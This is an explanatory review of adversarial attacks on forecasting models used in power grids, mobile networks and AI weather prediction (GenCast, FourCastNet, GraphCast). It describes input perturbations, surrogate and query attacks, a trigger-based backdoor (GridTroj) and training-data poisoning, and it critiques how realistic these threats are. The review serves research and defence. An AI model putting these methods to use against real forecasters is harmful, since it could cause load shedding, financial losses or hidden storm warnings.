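Researchers have probably traced the consequences of attacks on forecasts most fully for electricity demand. Many power stations need hours to start, so a grid operator has to use a demand forecast to choose today which stations will run tomorrow. If the forecast is too high, the operator pays for stations it didn't need. If it is too low, too few stations may be running, and the operator may have to cut off some customers.

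### From a forecast to a list of power stations

The list comes from a calculation called unit commitment. In the version Chen and colleagues use, a program chooses which generators to run each hour, and at what output, so that total output equals the forecast at the lowest fuel and start-up cost. Each generator has a minimum and maximum output, a minimum time it must stay on or off, and a ramp limit on how fast its output can change. The next day, economic dispatch divides the actual demand among the running generators. If they can't meet it, the operator cuts power to some customers (load shedding).

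In electricity markets, bids from buyers and sellers help determine which power stations run, but so does the operator's own forecast. According to *A Risk-Based Equilibrium Analysis of Energy Imbalance Reserve in Day-Ahead Electricity Markets* (2025), many operators also schedule stations outside the market, using a load forecast in place of buyers' bids. Training slides from ERCOT (2020), the Texas grid operator, describe such a process, in which the operator may order extra stations to run if the planned ones fall short of the forecast.

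Suppose a region has two stations, A and B, that can each produce up to 500 MW. Station A is already running and costs €40 per megawatt-hour. Station B costs €70 per megawatt-hour plus €8,000 to start, can't run below 100 MW, and must be ordered to start a day ahead. The table shows a four-hour evening peak, with no reserve.

| Actual demand | Forecast | Stations running | Cost of running them | Unserved demand |
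|---|---|---|---|---|
| 480 MW | 480 MW | A | €76,800 | 0 |
| 480 MW | 530 MW | A and B | €96,800 | 0 |
| 530 MW | 530 MW | A and B | €104,800 | 0 |
| 530 MW | 480 MW | A | €80,000 | 120 MWh |

A forecast that is 50 MW too high wastes €20,000, while one that is 50 MW too low leaves customers 30 MW short for four hours. If each megawatt-hour not supplied costs customers €10,000, the shortage costs them €1.2 million, 60 times the waste from the high forecast. The low forecast also cuts the cost of running the stations by €24,800, so anyone who counted only that cost would conclude that the attack saved money.

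An attack does damage here only if it moves the forecast across 500 MW, where the list of stations changes. A shift of the same size from 480 to 430 MW, or from 530 to 580 MW, leaves the list unchanged.

### What a bias costs an operator with reserves

Real operators hold reserve capacity because they expect forecasts to be wrong. *Grid-Oriented Probabilistic Load Forecasting for AI Data Centers* (2026) sizes the reserve with the newsvendor rule, named after a seller who must order newspapers before knowing how many people will buy one. Each extra megawatt of reserve costs c_R whatever happens, and saves c_S only if there would otherwise be a shortage. The operator should therefore keep adding reserve until

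chance of a shortage = c_R / c_S

If a megawatt of shortage costs 20 times as much as a megawatt of reserve, total cost is lowest when the reserve leaves a 5% chance of a shortage. For the earlier demand model, whose errors have a standard deviation of 100 MW, that means holding 164 MW above the forecast.

A bias moves the operator away from this best level, because raising the forecast by 50 MW has the same effect as buying 50 MW of extra reserve. With reserve at €1 per megawatt and shortage at €20, the average cost without an attack is €206. The table shows how much a bias adds to that cost.

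| Size of the bias | Forecast too high | Forecast too low |
|---|---|---|
| 10 MW | €1.0 | €1.1 |
| 50 MW | €20 | €34 |
| 100 MW | €61 | €172 |

A small bias adds little cost, and about the same amount in either direction, because the operator has already balanced the cost of reserve against the cost of shortage. The difference between forecasting too low and too high grows with the size of the bias and the price of a shortage. If shortage cost 1,000 times as much as reserve, a forecast 100 MW too low would add about seven times as much cost as one 100 MW too high, even though the operator would hold much more reserve to avoid shortages.

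The usual accuracy scores don't reflect the different costs of forecasting too high and too low, so *Reliable Grid Forecasting* (2026) proposes counting the two kinds of error separately. It also warns that inflating every forecast can make a model appear to need less reserve, so the operator has to check the bias too.

### False temperatures and Swiss demand

In 2019 Chen and colleagues simulated every step from a false temperature to a shortage. Their black-box attacker pushes the demand forecast up or down by changing only the temperatures. One method, "learn and attack", uses a surrogate model. The other, "gradient estimation", queries the real model twice for each temperature, once with the temperature raised slightly and once with it lowered, and estimates the slope from the difference.

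The data included hourly Swiss demand from January 2015 to May 2017 and day-ahead weather forecasts for cities such as Zurich and Basel. The researchers trained a feed-forward network, a recurrent network and an LSTM. The table gives the average error as a percentage of demand when the attacker could change each temperature by up to 4°F (2.2°C).

| Forecaster | No attack | Learn and attack | Gradient estimation |
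|---|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward network | 1.68% | 12.72% | 13.09% |
| Recurrent network | 1.58% | 9.82% | 11.68% |
| LSTM | 1.51% | 9.04% | 11.87% |

Even a 1°F change in temperature moved the recurrent network's forecast by more than 500 MW in some hours, when national demand was mostly between 6,500 and 9,500 MW. The query method did better, probably because it measured the slopes of the real model rather than those of a copy.

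The researchers fed the forecasts to a simulated power system with seven generators, a total capacity of 11,900 MW and a reserve of 3% of forecast demand. Pushing forecasts up over three weeks of test data raised costs. With small temperature changes, most of the extra cost came from starting generators. With larger ones, the extra cost on some days was four to five times the normal hourly cost of about $72,000. If that figure covers the whole day, the attack raised the day's cost by roughly a fifth.

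Attacks that pushed forecasts down led to load shedding on 19 of 70 days (27%) when the attacker used a surrogate model and 22 days (31%) when the attacker queried the forecasting model. Changing the temperature input by 4°F could lower the forecast by more than 1,000 MW, while a 3% reserve is only about 200 to 300 MW. In one example, the operator left a 1,500 MW generator off because of the low forecast and ran short of power at midday.

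The running generators also exceeded their ramp limits on 90% and 86% of days. A false forecast can make the predicted morning rise in demand too gradual, so that the scheduled generators can't increase their output fast enough when the real rise comes, even if their total capacity is sufficient. The researchers give no figure for ramp violations without an attack, so some of these violations may be due to the simulated system itself.

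The study shows that forecasts biased too high and too low cause different kinds of harm, but not how much worse one is than the other. It counts the days with load shedding without estimating how much demand went unserved or what that would cost.

The simulated grid was also much simpler than a real one. It used Swiss demand but textbook generator settings, and it set no limits on how much power the lines could carry. With only seven generators, leaving one switched off removes a large share of supply. A grid with many smaller stations, or with hydropower that can start within minutes, would probably be affected less.

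The simulation doesn't include anyone checking the forecast. It applies the day-ahead schedule directly to actual demand, whereas real operators make new forecasts closer to the time and can order more stations to run. A staff paper from FERC, the US energy regulator, describes these orders as "operator-initiated commitments", which fall outside the market's normal economics. Someone would probably question a national forecast that was 1,000 MW below normal for the weather. A smaller bias might go unnoticed, but the reserve would cover more of it.

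The surrogate attacker also had an unusual advantage, because the researchers trained the surrogate on the same data as the real model. They acknowledge that a smaller or different dataset could weaken the attack. The query attacker needed access to the operator's forecaster instead of that data, and few grid operators are likely to give outsiders such access.

### When a high forecast is the dangerous one

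In these examples, a forecast that is too low does more damage because it is a forecast of demand. The operator subtracts expected wind and solar output from demand to find how much the other power stations must produce, so overestimating solar output has the same effect as underestimating demand.

Solar producers can face a similar risk. *An AI-Based Decision-Support Pipeline for Day-Ahead Photovoltaic Forecasting* (2026) considers a plant that commits in advance to an output c and then produces Y. Each unit it promises but fails to deliver costs r, and each unit it delivers beyond the promise costs 1. The cheapest commitment is the one for which

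chance that Y falls below c = 1 / (1 + r)

If r is 3, the plant should promise an amount that it expects to fall short of only a quarter of the time. An attacker who wants the plant to lose money would usually push its output forecast up. In the study's comparison, one model had a larger RMSE than a combination of several models but led to cheaper commitments.

Biases of this kind can be very expensive even without an attacker. *How optimistic inflow forecasts distort dispatch, prices, and contracts* (2026) examines Brazil, which relies heavily on hydropower. If planners expect too much water to flow into the reservoirs, they turn on thermal power stations too late. When the water doesn't arrive, they need more thermal power at once, including from the most expensive stations, and may still have to shed load. Across 2,000 simulated five-year periods, operating under the optimistic forecasts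 cost about seven times as much on average as operating under the alternative policy.

That multiple counts only the costs of thermal generation and shortages, so it would be smaller if measured against all electricity costs. It also depends on the model's high penalty for shedding load. But reservoirs make a lasting bias worse than a series of separate daily errors, because water used today is unavailable for months afterwards.

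### Mobile networks

A mobile network has a similar problem with capacity. An operator that reserves too little for the next few minutes breaks its service agreements, while one that reserves too much wastes money. Miermont, Fiandrino and Suarez-Tangil, in *On the Effects of Online Black-Box Attacks against Mobile Network Capacity Forecasters*, attacked a model that has this imbalance built into its training. If z is the forecast capacity minus the actual traffic, on a scale where 1 is roughly the highest traffic in the training data, the cost is

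1 − 0.1z if z is zero or less
1 − 10z if z is between 0 and 0.1
z − 0.1 if z is above 0.1

The ideal forecast is therefore 0.1 above the traffic, where the cost is zero. Pushing it up by 0.1 costs 0.1, but pushing it down by the same amount costs 1. Pushing it down further adds little to the cost, because the agreement is already broken.

The attacker controls some devices on the network and can make them send more data or disconnect them. At each step, the attacker estimates the next traffic value and queries the model, or a surrogate, for three forecasts: one with the latest reading unchanged, one with traffic added and one with traffic removed. The attacker then makes whichever change should cost the operator most. The attacker doesn't alter earlier readings, so this attack avoids the conflict between overlapping windows that affects many other attacks.

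The researchers tested it on 25 areas of central Milan and on 30 cells in a 5G dataset from the International Telecommunication Union (ITU). The table shows results for changes of 0.1 made by an attacker with fairly good traffic estimates.

| | Milan, no attack | Milan, attack | ITU, no attack | ITU, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average cost | 0.13 | 0.31 | 0.13 | 0.23 |
| Forecasts that were too low | 2.9% | 10.5% | 2.3% | 4.4% |

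The attack moved the forecasts by similar amounts in both datasets, about 21% on average in Milan and 17% in the ITU data. It did more damage in Milan because more of the original forecasts there were just above the actual traffic, where a small reduction could cause a shortage. These forecasts were the most economical before the attack, so an operator that cuts waste also becomes more vulnerable to the attack.

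The attack pushes some forecasts down and others up. If a forecast is too far above the traffic to bring below it, the attacker pushes it further up so that the operator wastes more capacity. The upward and downward pushes partly cancel out in the mean error, so the average cost would reveal more of the attack.

When this attacker knew the next traffic value exactly, the cost in Milan rose to about 3.1 times its normal level, compared with 2.4 times with the good estimates. The researchers simulated those estimates by adding unbiased noise to the true values, and the errors in a real traffic forecast would probably suit the attacker less.

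They also retrained models on the attacked data and tested them on clean data. With changes of 0.2, the well-aimed attack raised the cost by only 0.02, while changes in random directions raised it by 0.25. An attack that effectively misleads a trained model may therefore work poorly for corrupting training data.

### Aiming at the cost itself

The network attacker chooses each change by its effect on the operator's costs. In general, if a(ŷ) is the decision that someone makes from a forecast ŷ, and C(a, y) is what the decision costs once the true values y are known, the attacker wants to

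maximise C( a( f(x + δ) ), y ) subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Regret is the extra cost of acting on the forecast instead of the true values. Developers can use it to train better forecasters. *Decision-Focused Learning via Tangent-Space Projection of Prediction Error* (2026) does this by filtering out the parts of the forecast error that don't affect the decision. An attacker can instead increase regret by using the attack budget only on errors that do affect the decision.

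Much of a forecast error can be irrelevant to a factory's costs. Kortmann and Cramer tested an untargeted attack on electricity price forecasts and a mirror attack, which makes cheap hours look expensive. The untargeted attack changed the forecasts two to three times as much but cost the factories less, because it often moved the whole day's forecast prices up or down together. When that happens, the same hours still look cheapest, so a factory that must make a fixed amount each day barely changes its schedule.

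The mirror attack changes the order of the hours, but it had to be large to do serious harm. Flexible scheduling saved a simulated aluminium plant €305,000 in November 2024. Changes of about a tenth of a standard deviation, the largest that the researchers thought a person might overlook, added €16,800 to the bill. Changes five times as large added €401,500 and turned the saving into a loss. The attack was less effective in summer, when solar power gives daily prices a strong pattern that is hard to reverse.

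Earlier attacks also targeted the cost of decisions based on forecasts. *Vulnerability of Machine Learning Approaches Applied in IoT-based Smart Grid* (2023), a review, describes one on renewable energy forecasts that maximised economic cost and carbon emissions. In a follow-up to the Swiss study, *Vulnerabilities of Power System Operations to Load Forecasting Data Injection Attacks*, Chen, Tan and colleagues (2019) targeted the cost of real-time dispatch on two standard test grids, with 14 and 118 connection points. Power lines in these grids have limited capacity, so the location of forecast errors matters as well as their total.

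Finding the most harmful attack exactly would be very hard because the attacker has to predict two rounds of the operator's decisions, so the researchers used a greedy search. It finds lines and generators near their limits, picks a nearby location, tests both raising and lowering its demand forecast, and keeps the change more likely to alter the list of generators. If the list stays the same, the search adds another location.

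With accurate temperatures, the 14-point grid never shed load. An attacker who knew the grid's layout and changed temperatures by up to 5°F caused load shedding on more than 100 of 122 test days. Changing the temperature forecast for a single location was enough on more than 40 days. Attackers who chose locations and directions at random still did considerable damage, which suggests that the test grid was fragile as well as the forecaster. Its generators could produce over 1.5 times the yearly peak, but the reserve was again only 3%, and generators that had been left off couldn't cover a shortfall. There is less evidence from the larger grid, since the researchers show its results for only one day.

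GridTroj, a more recent attack from *Mind the Intention* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026), plants a trigger in the training data so that, when the trigger appears, the trained model outputs a false forecast chosen for the damage it would do. To design this forecast, the attacker first scales the values for different parts of the day up and down to find the hours that affect operating costs most. The attacker then searches past data for a real stretch of values that would be especially harmful in those hours, and adjusts it slightly to increase the harm. Starting from real data helps keep the forecast plausible.

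The tests used local distribution networks with 13 to 123 connection points. The table shows how far the operating result was from the best possible one, averaged over four networks. BackTime is an earlier trigger attack that uses a simple preset pattern as its target.

| Task | No attack | BackTime | GridTroj |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping voltage stable | 11% | 46% | 87% |
| Choosing the cheapest supply | 1.3% | 13% | 19% |
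| Both, with electric-car charging | 3.1% | 17% | 28% |

Without the part that plans the target around costs, GridTroj's result on the second task fell to about 14%, almost the same as BackTime's, so the choice of target explains most of the advantage there. In an example from the third task, the false forecast overstated solar output, so the batteries didn't store enough energy beforehand. The network then had to buy power at peak prices and interrupt car charging in the evening. Other decisions, such as the transformer settings, didn't change.

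The comparison with older cost-based attacks is less useful, because those used simpler forecasters. GridTroj also assumes the attacker can observe the inputs and outputs of both the forecaster and the operator's optimisation. An outsider could guess that underestimating demand is dangerous, but would find it much harder to work out when errors in a particular network's solar forecast do the most harm.

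### Restarting a grid after a blackout

The same forecast error can be harmless at one moment and serious at another. Chao and colleagues simulated the recovery of a 123-point network after a blackout. The operator splits the network into four small grids and reconnects customers in stages, using demand forecasts to plan each stage. The attacker changes a few of the weather readings used to forecast demand at seven locations.

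One small grid recovered fully despite the attack. In the other three, the plan failed at some stage and left about 1%, 22% and 81% of demand without power. The attack that caused the 81% loss changed only four readings.

In that grid, the forecast was 21 kW off at the first stage, and the main generators absorbed the difference. At the second stage, the operator had planned for 2,822 kW and actual demand was 2,844 kW. The error was only 22 kW, but by then the generators could raise their output only by a limited amount, and the plan failed.

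An error of 22 kW is less than 0.8% of the demand. The researchers assume that the forecasts would have been accurate without the attack, but even the Swiss national forecasts were off by about 1.5% on ordinary days, and demand in a small area is usually harder to predict. A recovery plan this tight would probably often fail even without an attack. The researchers propose having other generators carry more of the load in the early stages so that the main ones keep some spare capacity, which would help with or without an attack.

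## Inventing or hiding extreme weather in AI weather forecasts

Several of the attacks on demand forecasts began with a false temperature. An attacker could also steer the weather forecast that supplies the temperature. This would affect flood warnings and evacuations as well as power stations.

Weather services have traditionally made forecasts by simulating the physics of the atmosphere on supercomputers. Models trained on past weather data now match or beat those simulations on many measures and can produce a forecast in minutes on a single computer. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) has developed one, called AIFS, in addition to its physics-based model.

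### From scattered readings to a moving grid

A global model needs a value for every point on a grid, but stations, ships, balloons, aircraft and satellites take readings at irregular places and times. Data assimilation merges these readings into a complete grid. It starts with a short forecast from the previous grid, called the background, and adjusts it towards the new readings. For one grid point and one reading, the calculation is

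new value = background + K × ( reading − background ), with K = σ_b² / ( σ_b² + σ_o² )

where σ_b and σ_o are the typical errors of the background and the reading. Suppose the background is 20 degrees with a typical error of 1 degree, and a nearby instrument reads 22 degrees with a typical error of 2. K is then 0.2, and the grid value becomes 20.4 degrees. An attacker who falsified the reading by 1 degree would move the grid value by 0.2 degrees, or less if other instruments covered the same place. Real systems calculate millions of values together, and each reading also affects neighbouring grid points.

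A learned model then predicts how the grid will change over time. Google's GenCast takes the two latest grids, 12 hours apart, and generates the next one. It then uses that grid as input for the next step, so four steps give a two-day forecast. GenCast is a diffusion model: it starts each step from random noise and removes the noise in 40 stages, guided by the two earlier grids. Different starting noise gives a different forecast, and a set of these forecasts, called an ensemble, shows the range of likely weather.

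### The attack on GenCast

The best-known attack on such a model comes from Imgrund, Eisenhofer and Rieck (2025), in *Adversarial Observations in Weather Forecasting*. Their attacker knows GenCast's parameters, changes the two latest grids, and chooses a region and a weather variable:

minimise V( S( f( X_t + δ_t, X_{t−1} + δ_{t−1} ) ) )

S selects a region of the forecast, and V turns the weather there into a single number. To invent a storm over London, the attacker sets S to select the grid points between 51 and 52 degrees north and within 1 degree of the Greenwich meridian, and defines V as minus the lowest wind speed among them. Minimising V raises the wind across the whole area. This is a directional attack because the attacker doesn't specify a particular wind speed.

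The attacker needs to know how V responds to each of millions of input values. Tracing this exactly through a two-day forecast would take too much computation, because it means working back through 4 × 40 = 160 passes of the network. Earlier attacks on diffusion models used a shortcut from training, which is to choose one noise level at random and remove all the noise in a single pass. The resulting estimates of V's response are unreliable because the inputs can change the forecast a lot from a high noise level but affect only the details from a low one.

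Imgrund and colleagues instead use two passes for each 12-hour step, the first from a high noise level and the second from a lower one. A two-day forecast takes 8 passes instead of 160. They improve the perturbation over 50 rounds, with new random noise each round, so that it works for most forecasts in an ensemble.

### Why a zero-mean change can still bias the forecast

The attacker has to keep the average change to each variable across the globe at zero and the standard deviation of the changes below a limit ε. The researchers chose these rules to make the perturbation resemble ordinary measurement noise.

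A zero average in the input doesn't imply a zero average effect on the forecast, because some places matter more than others. Suppose tomorrow's temperature in a city depends on four grid points, with weights of 0.6, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1. An attacker who adds 3 degrees at the first point and subtracts 1 degree at each of the others leaves the average input unchanged, but raises the forecast by 0.6 × 3 − 0.4 × 1 = 1.4 degrees. For a linear forecast from n grid points, the largest possible shift under these two rules is

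n × ε × ( standard deviation of the weights )

This is zero only if every point has the same weight. A two-day forecast for one city depends much more on some parts of the world than on others, so the zero-mean rule offers little protection.

The limit on the standard deviation is also weaker than it appears, because it applies to the whole globe rather than to each point. If a forecast depended equally on 100 of the grid's 65,160 points, an attacker could change those 100 by about 25 times ε and leave the rest almost untouched. These changes would look like noise in a global statistic but not on a map of the region.

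### What "0.1% of the measurements" means

Imgrund and colleagues write that their attack changes less than 0.1% of the measurements, comparable to tampering with one satellite. The attacker may change every point on the grid, so this figure is not the share of values altered. The percentages in their experiments are increases in noise relative to the background error.

The squares of independent errors add, so a fairly large perturbation increases the total error only slightly. If the perturbation's standard deviation is 7% of the normal error, the total rises by about 0.25%, since √(1 + 0.07²) ≈ 1.0025. The researchers' maximum increase was 0.25%. Ueyama, Kawamoto and Kera (2026), in *Guided Diffusion Sampling for Precipitation Forecast Interventions*, reran the attack with a limit of 0.07 in normalised units, taken from the original code, which is consistent with this reading. By the same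 calculation, an increase of 0.1% corresponds to a perturbation of about 4.5% of the normal error.

The comparison with one satellite is rough. About 100 satellites supply data to ECMWF's assimilation system, so Imgrund and colleagues reason that an average one accounts for about 1% of the total observation error, and they set their limit lower to be cautious. But a satellite's share of the error doesn't show how far it can move a grid value. If its readings had 1% of the weight at some point, they would have to be wrong by 4.5 times the normal background error to shift the value there by 4.5% of that error. Quality checks compare readings with the best available estimate and might reject such a large discrepancy. With 10% of the weight, readings wrong by less than half the normal background error would be enough, and that would be much easier to hide.

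### Inventing extreme weather

For the main test, the researchers picked 100 sites at random from the world's 1,000 most populous urban centres, including Leipzig, Los Angeles and Ho Chi Minh City, and a random time in 2022 for each. The attacker tried to make the model forecast extreme wind, heat or rain there by changing the grids two days earlier. The threshold for extreme weather was high; Ueyama and colleagues, using the same kind of threshold for rain, found only 219 cases worldwide in 2022.

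The last column of the table comes from a smaller test in which the researchers went back to the one-pass shortcut.

| Variable | Noise increase needed for an extreme forecast, on average | Change in the forecast at the 0.25% limit | Share of the effect left with one pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wind speed (12-hour average) | about 0.08% | +30.7 m/s | 59% |
| Temperature | about 0.08% | +24.6°C | 72% |
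| Rain in 12 hours | under 0.05% | +221 mm | 34% |

Two earlier attacks on diffusion models did much worse. AdvDM, designed for image generators, never reached the extreme threshold within the limit. DP-Attacker, designed for robot controllers, reached it only for temperature. Attacks on sites farther from the equator needed somewhat more noise, but the average amount was still within the limit.

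These effects are very large, and the largest would defeat the attacker's purpose because no forecaster would believe a temperature 24.6 degrees above normal in Ho Chi Minh City. A bounded or exact-target attack would be more useful, and the smaller noise levels in the table suggest that an attacker could carry one out.

The study doesn't show how success depends on lead time, because every invented event was two days away. With a longer lead time, a small change would have more time to grow, but the weather service would also make more new forecasts that could correct the false one.

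### Hiding real events

Imgrund and colleagues also tried to hide three real events by changing the grids two and a half days before each peak. For Cyclone Amphan, which struck India and Bangladesh in 2020, the attack removed all the forecast rain from the target area. In the altered forecast, the storm dropped its rain over the sea and weakened before it reached land, which looked plausible.

The attack on the forecast of the 2006 European heat wave was less subtle. The attacker minimised the predicted temperature in the eastern part of the heat wave, but this also removed the heat from neighbouring areas and lowered the forecast around the North Sea to between 5 and 10 degrees in midsummer. The researchers suggest aiming for a chosen temperature instead, which would make it an exact-target attack.

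For Hurricane Katrina in 2005, the attacker tried to lower the forecast wind speed at the real landfall site near New Orleans and raise it at another place on the coast. The storm's forecast track, which the researchers followed by its lowest air pressure, shifted from New Orleans to the chosen site. The attacker had targeted only wind, but the pressure changed too, so the whole storm moved in the forecast.

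These three cases show that the attack can work, but not how often. Ueyama and colleagues tested it more broadly for rain, running it on all 219 extreme cases from 2022. They wanted physically plausible perturbations because they were interested in whether people could one day reduce real rainfall by changing the atmosphere. The GenCast attack removed more rain than their own method, in some cases almost all of it. But the missing rain often did not reappear nearby, which they consider unrealistic, whereas their method moved some of it into neighbouring areas.

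That result casts some doubt on how plausible the hidden storms would look to a meteorologist. The two tests differ, though, because Ueyama and colleagues changed only temperature and wind, and did so 12 hours before the rain instead of two and a half days before. Their calculation took only about 14 seconds per event.

### Changing one place and leaving the rest alone

The heat-wave attack changed the weather far outside its target area. Deng and colleagues designed their FABLE attack, which targets chosen locations, to avoid this. It uses wavelets, which in their simplest form replace two neighbouring values with their average and difference. For example, temperatures of 20 and 22 degrees have an average of 21 and a difference of 2. Increasing the difference to 4 gives 19 and 23 degrees without changing the average.

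FABLE does this in time, latitude and longitude at once, so each block of eight values becomes one average and seven kinds of difference. It keeps the averages unchanged and allows the largest changes in the finest detail. The zero-mean rule therefore holds within almost every small block, as well as over the whole globe.

The researchers attacked CLCRN, a neural network that forecasts 12 days of weather at 1,320 North American locations, and a modified version of Nvidia's FourCastNet that forecasts three days on a coarse global grid. For temperature, they tried to raise or lower the forecast at one place by 9 to 10 degrees, with smaller changes just before and after. For rain, they tried to turn an ordinary forecast into an extreme one, or the reverse.

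The table compares FABLE with PGD, the method from the wind power study. The first two columns of numbers are totals in standardised units, so they can be compared only within the same test.

| Test | Attack | Distance from target, chosen place | Unwanted change elsewhere | Average change to each input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North American temperature | FABLE | 0.37 | 1.3 | 0.014 |
| | PGD | 0.41 | 9.7 | 0.035 |
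| Global temperature | FABLE | 3.05 | 21.6 | 0.009 |
| | PGD | 0.69 | 36.6 | 0.021 |
| North American rain | FABLE | 69.4 | 60.9 | 0.045 |
| | PGD | 63.0 | 144.0 | 0.267 |
| | Random noise | 69.0 | 5,143 | 0.927 |

FABLE changed the inputs less than PGD and caused less disturbance away from the chosen place, but on the global data it ended more than four times as far from its target as PGD did. On the same data, an older method based on the Adam optimiser did better than FABLE both at the chosen place (0.63) and elsewhere (14.5), although it changed the inputs more than twice as much.

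For rain, FABLE brought forecasts no closer to the target than the best of several random noise patterns did, so there is little evidence that it steered them. The comparison also omits how far forecasts were from the target before any attack, so it is hard to tell how much of the requested 9 or 10 degrees FABLE achieved in the temperature tests.

The attack could change any single value by up to 2.5 standard deviations, or about 53 degrees on the global temperature data. That limit rules out almost nothing, so it is mainly the penalty on changes that keeps them small, with an average of only about 0.2 degrees on those data.

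### Steering towards a preset weather map

*Forecasting Fails* (Arif, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes attacks that would move, delay or hide a hurricane, but its experiments steer only temperature. The researchers tried to make FourCastNet's 24-hour forecast match the temperatures forecast for 120 hours ahead, so the target was a realistic weather map for a different day.

WAAPO, a method from Arif and colleagues, minimises the squared distance between the forecast and the attacker's target, plus penalties for extreme values and abrupt jumps between neighbouring points. The attacker can restrict the changes to certain variables or to one region. When the attacker could change all 20 variables, the 24-hour temperature forecast was closer to the target than to the real weather, and the result was similar when the attacker could change only the temperature near the ground. When the changes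 also had to stay within a patch over South America, the forecast temperatures there shifted but did not match the target. They suspect that the model mixes information between places and so dilutes a local change.

They call the perturbations imperceptible because they were smaller than random noise with a standard deviation of 0.3, which FourCastNet tolerates well. The total size of the temperature-only perturbation was 0.565 times that of the noise. But the noise covers all 20 variables, while the perturbation is concentrated in one. The typical change to a temperature was therefore

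0.565 × 0.3 × √20 ≈ 0.76 standard deviations

which is about 16 degrees if global temperatures vary as much as they do in the data that Deng and colleagues used. The same calculation for the South American patch gives about 0.6 standard deviations. An operator would have no trouble noticing changes of that size.

*Adversarial Attacks on Downstream Weather Forecasting Models* (2025) describes a two-stage attack that steers the forecast paths of tropical cyclones in GraphCast, an earlier Google model. The first stage designs false forecast maps in which a storm-tracking program would find the desired path. The second searches for inputs that would make GraphCast produce those maps. This search can fail even with a generous limit of three standard deviations on changes to the inputs. GraphCast generates 38 maps from only two, so there may be no allowed input that produces the sequence the attacker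 wants. The Monday and Tuesday model had the same problem with three forecasts and two inputs.

In *Exploring Adversarial Attacks in AI Weather Models*, Froelich and Engelke (2026) also controlled cyclone tracks, this time those predicted by a version of GraphCast for operational forecasting. In the attacked forecasts, temperature and wind changed unrealistically from place to place, and storms were even blurrier than learned models normally make them. A forecaster who looked closely at the storm might notice these flaws, but they would not show in its track.

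### Could someone do this to a real forecast?

All of these attacks edit the merged grid, which outsiders don't control. Someone who falsified a satellite's readings would have to work out which false readings would produce the desired grid after assimilation. There may be none, because data from other instruments counteract the false readings and each reading also affects neighbouring points. Fine patterns like FABLE's, which depend on differences between adjacent points, would probably be the hardest to produce this way.

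Imgrund and colleagues acknowledge this gap but reply that their attacker adds only a little noise, and that a polar-orbiting satellite passes over every grid point about twice a day, so an attacker could use one to make small changes everywhere. That answers the objection about the size and coverage of the changes, but not the one about their pattern. As of December 2026, no one appears to have published a test that runs an attack on a learned weather model through a working assimilation system.

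Timing is also difficult because the attacker has to choose the false readings before the grids exist. Imgrund and colleagues suggest using a forecast of those grids instead. GenCast also makes a new forecast every 12 hours, and each grid serves as input to two of them. A perturbation designed for one forecast therefore also enters another, and a hidden hurricane would probably reappear in the next clean forecast unless the attacker kept falsifying readings. The researchers reply that prolonging the attack could also help the attacker, because assimilation carries earlier errors forward and would allow smaller changes over more time.

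The assumption that the attacker knows the model's parameters is much easier to defend, because developers have published the parameters of GenCast, GraphCast, FourCastNet and many other models. If developers stopped publishing them, an attacker would have to learn about the model from its forecasts. Imgrund and colleagues calculate that 1,000 queries, a small number for a black-box attack, would take 500 days at one every 12 hours. An attacker could train a surrogate model, but that would also be slow.

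An attacker's access to the data is harder to judge. Governments already have access because they operate most weather satellites. Hackers have also reached weather agencies. Arif and colleagues cite a 2014 attack that hit four websites of NOAA, the US weather and ocean agency, and temporarily disrupted satellite images. But interrupting a data feed is far easier than inserting a precisely designed pattern into it.

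Forecasters also compare several models. Imgrund and colleagues consider a service that consults a physics-based model whenever the learned one predicts extreme weather. They object that a hidden storm would never trigger the check, but this isn't a problem if forecasters look at both models every day. They also object that a disagreement wouldn't prove an attack, since learned models sometimes predict extreme events earlier. That is correct, but a forecaster doesn't need proof of an attack to treat a disputed hurricane track with caution.

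Comparing models helps only if the attack affects them differently. Models that start from the same merged grid would all receive the false data, but a perturbation designed for one may do little to another. Su and colleagues found this with some of the traffic forecasts they attacked, though weather models might behave differently. Imgrund and colleagues recommend delaying large-scale use of learned weather models until their data sources are fully trustworthy. That advice may therefore be too strong for a service that also runs other models, but it makes more sense for one that relies on a single learned model.

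The researchers reported the weakness to GenCast's developers. Weather agencies do not appear to have published an official response. The closest thing to one is a white paper for ECMWF, *Explainability and Adversarial Vulnerability in AI-Based Weather Forecasting Systems*, which Mahendran, Schmidt and Benn-Maksimovic (2026) wrote for the technology company Eviden. Two ECMWF employees were among its reviewers. Mahendran and colleagues know of no such attack outside research and point out that most would first require a security breach. They accept that open models make the white-box assumption realistic, but suggest that an attacker might not find a noise-sized perturbation that fools several models at once.

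Mahendran and colleagues also argue that attacks on physics-based models would take too many resources to be feasible, because these models don't provide gradients as readily as learned models do. That may overstate the difference, since ECMWF's assimilation system already uses a linearised version of its physics model to calculate similar gradients.

The merging step may not protect forecasts for long. ECMWF is developing a model that predicts the weather directly from observations, without first building a grid. Imgrund and colleagues expect such models to make attacks easier, because an attacker could calculate how the forecast responds to each reading. Researchers could also use such a model to test Imgrund and colleagues' main claim directly, by altering only one satellite's readings.

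## Biasing the model during training: falsified history and hidden triggers

The attacks on weather models leave the model unchanged, so its forecasts return to normal once the inputs are accurate. An attacker who alters the training data changes the model's parameters, so the bias persists even if every later input is accurate. It can last until someone retrains the model on clean data.

### A tilted trend line

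Suppose a planner fits a straight line to nine years of peak electricity demand. Demand was 1,000 MW every year, so the correct line is flat. An attacker who can edit the records subtracts 30 MW from each of the first two years and adds 30 MW to each of the last two. If the years run from −4 to 4, the slope of the best-fitting line becomes

[ (−4)(−30) + (−3)(−30) + 3 × 30 + 4 × 30 ] / 60 = 7 MW per year

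where 60 is the sum of the squared year numbers. The line now predicts 1,035 MW for the tenth year and 1,070 MW for the fifteenth. Both errors are larger than any single change to the records, although average demand in the records is still 1,000 MW. Years near the ends of the record have the most influence on the slope. Adding 30 MW to the middle year would raise the whole line by 3.3 MW without tilting it.

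Accurate new data weaken the bias only gradually. If the planner adds the true figure for the tenth year and refits the line, the forecast for the fifteenth year is still about 1,048 MW.

### The company that shifts its profits

In the Monday and Tuesday example, the attacker targeted an autoregressive model that had already been fitted. *Attacking Data Transforming Learners at Training Time* (Alfeld, Vartanian and colleagues, 2019) shows how to influence a model before it is fitted. In its example, the buyer of a company fits a model to past quarterly profits, and the owner wants the model to forecast high profits. The owner delays some sales and moves large purchases into quarters that were already poor, which can be legal. Later quarters then look like a recovery, and the model learns that profits have momentum.

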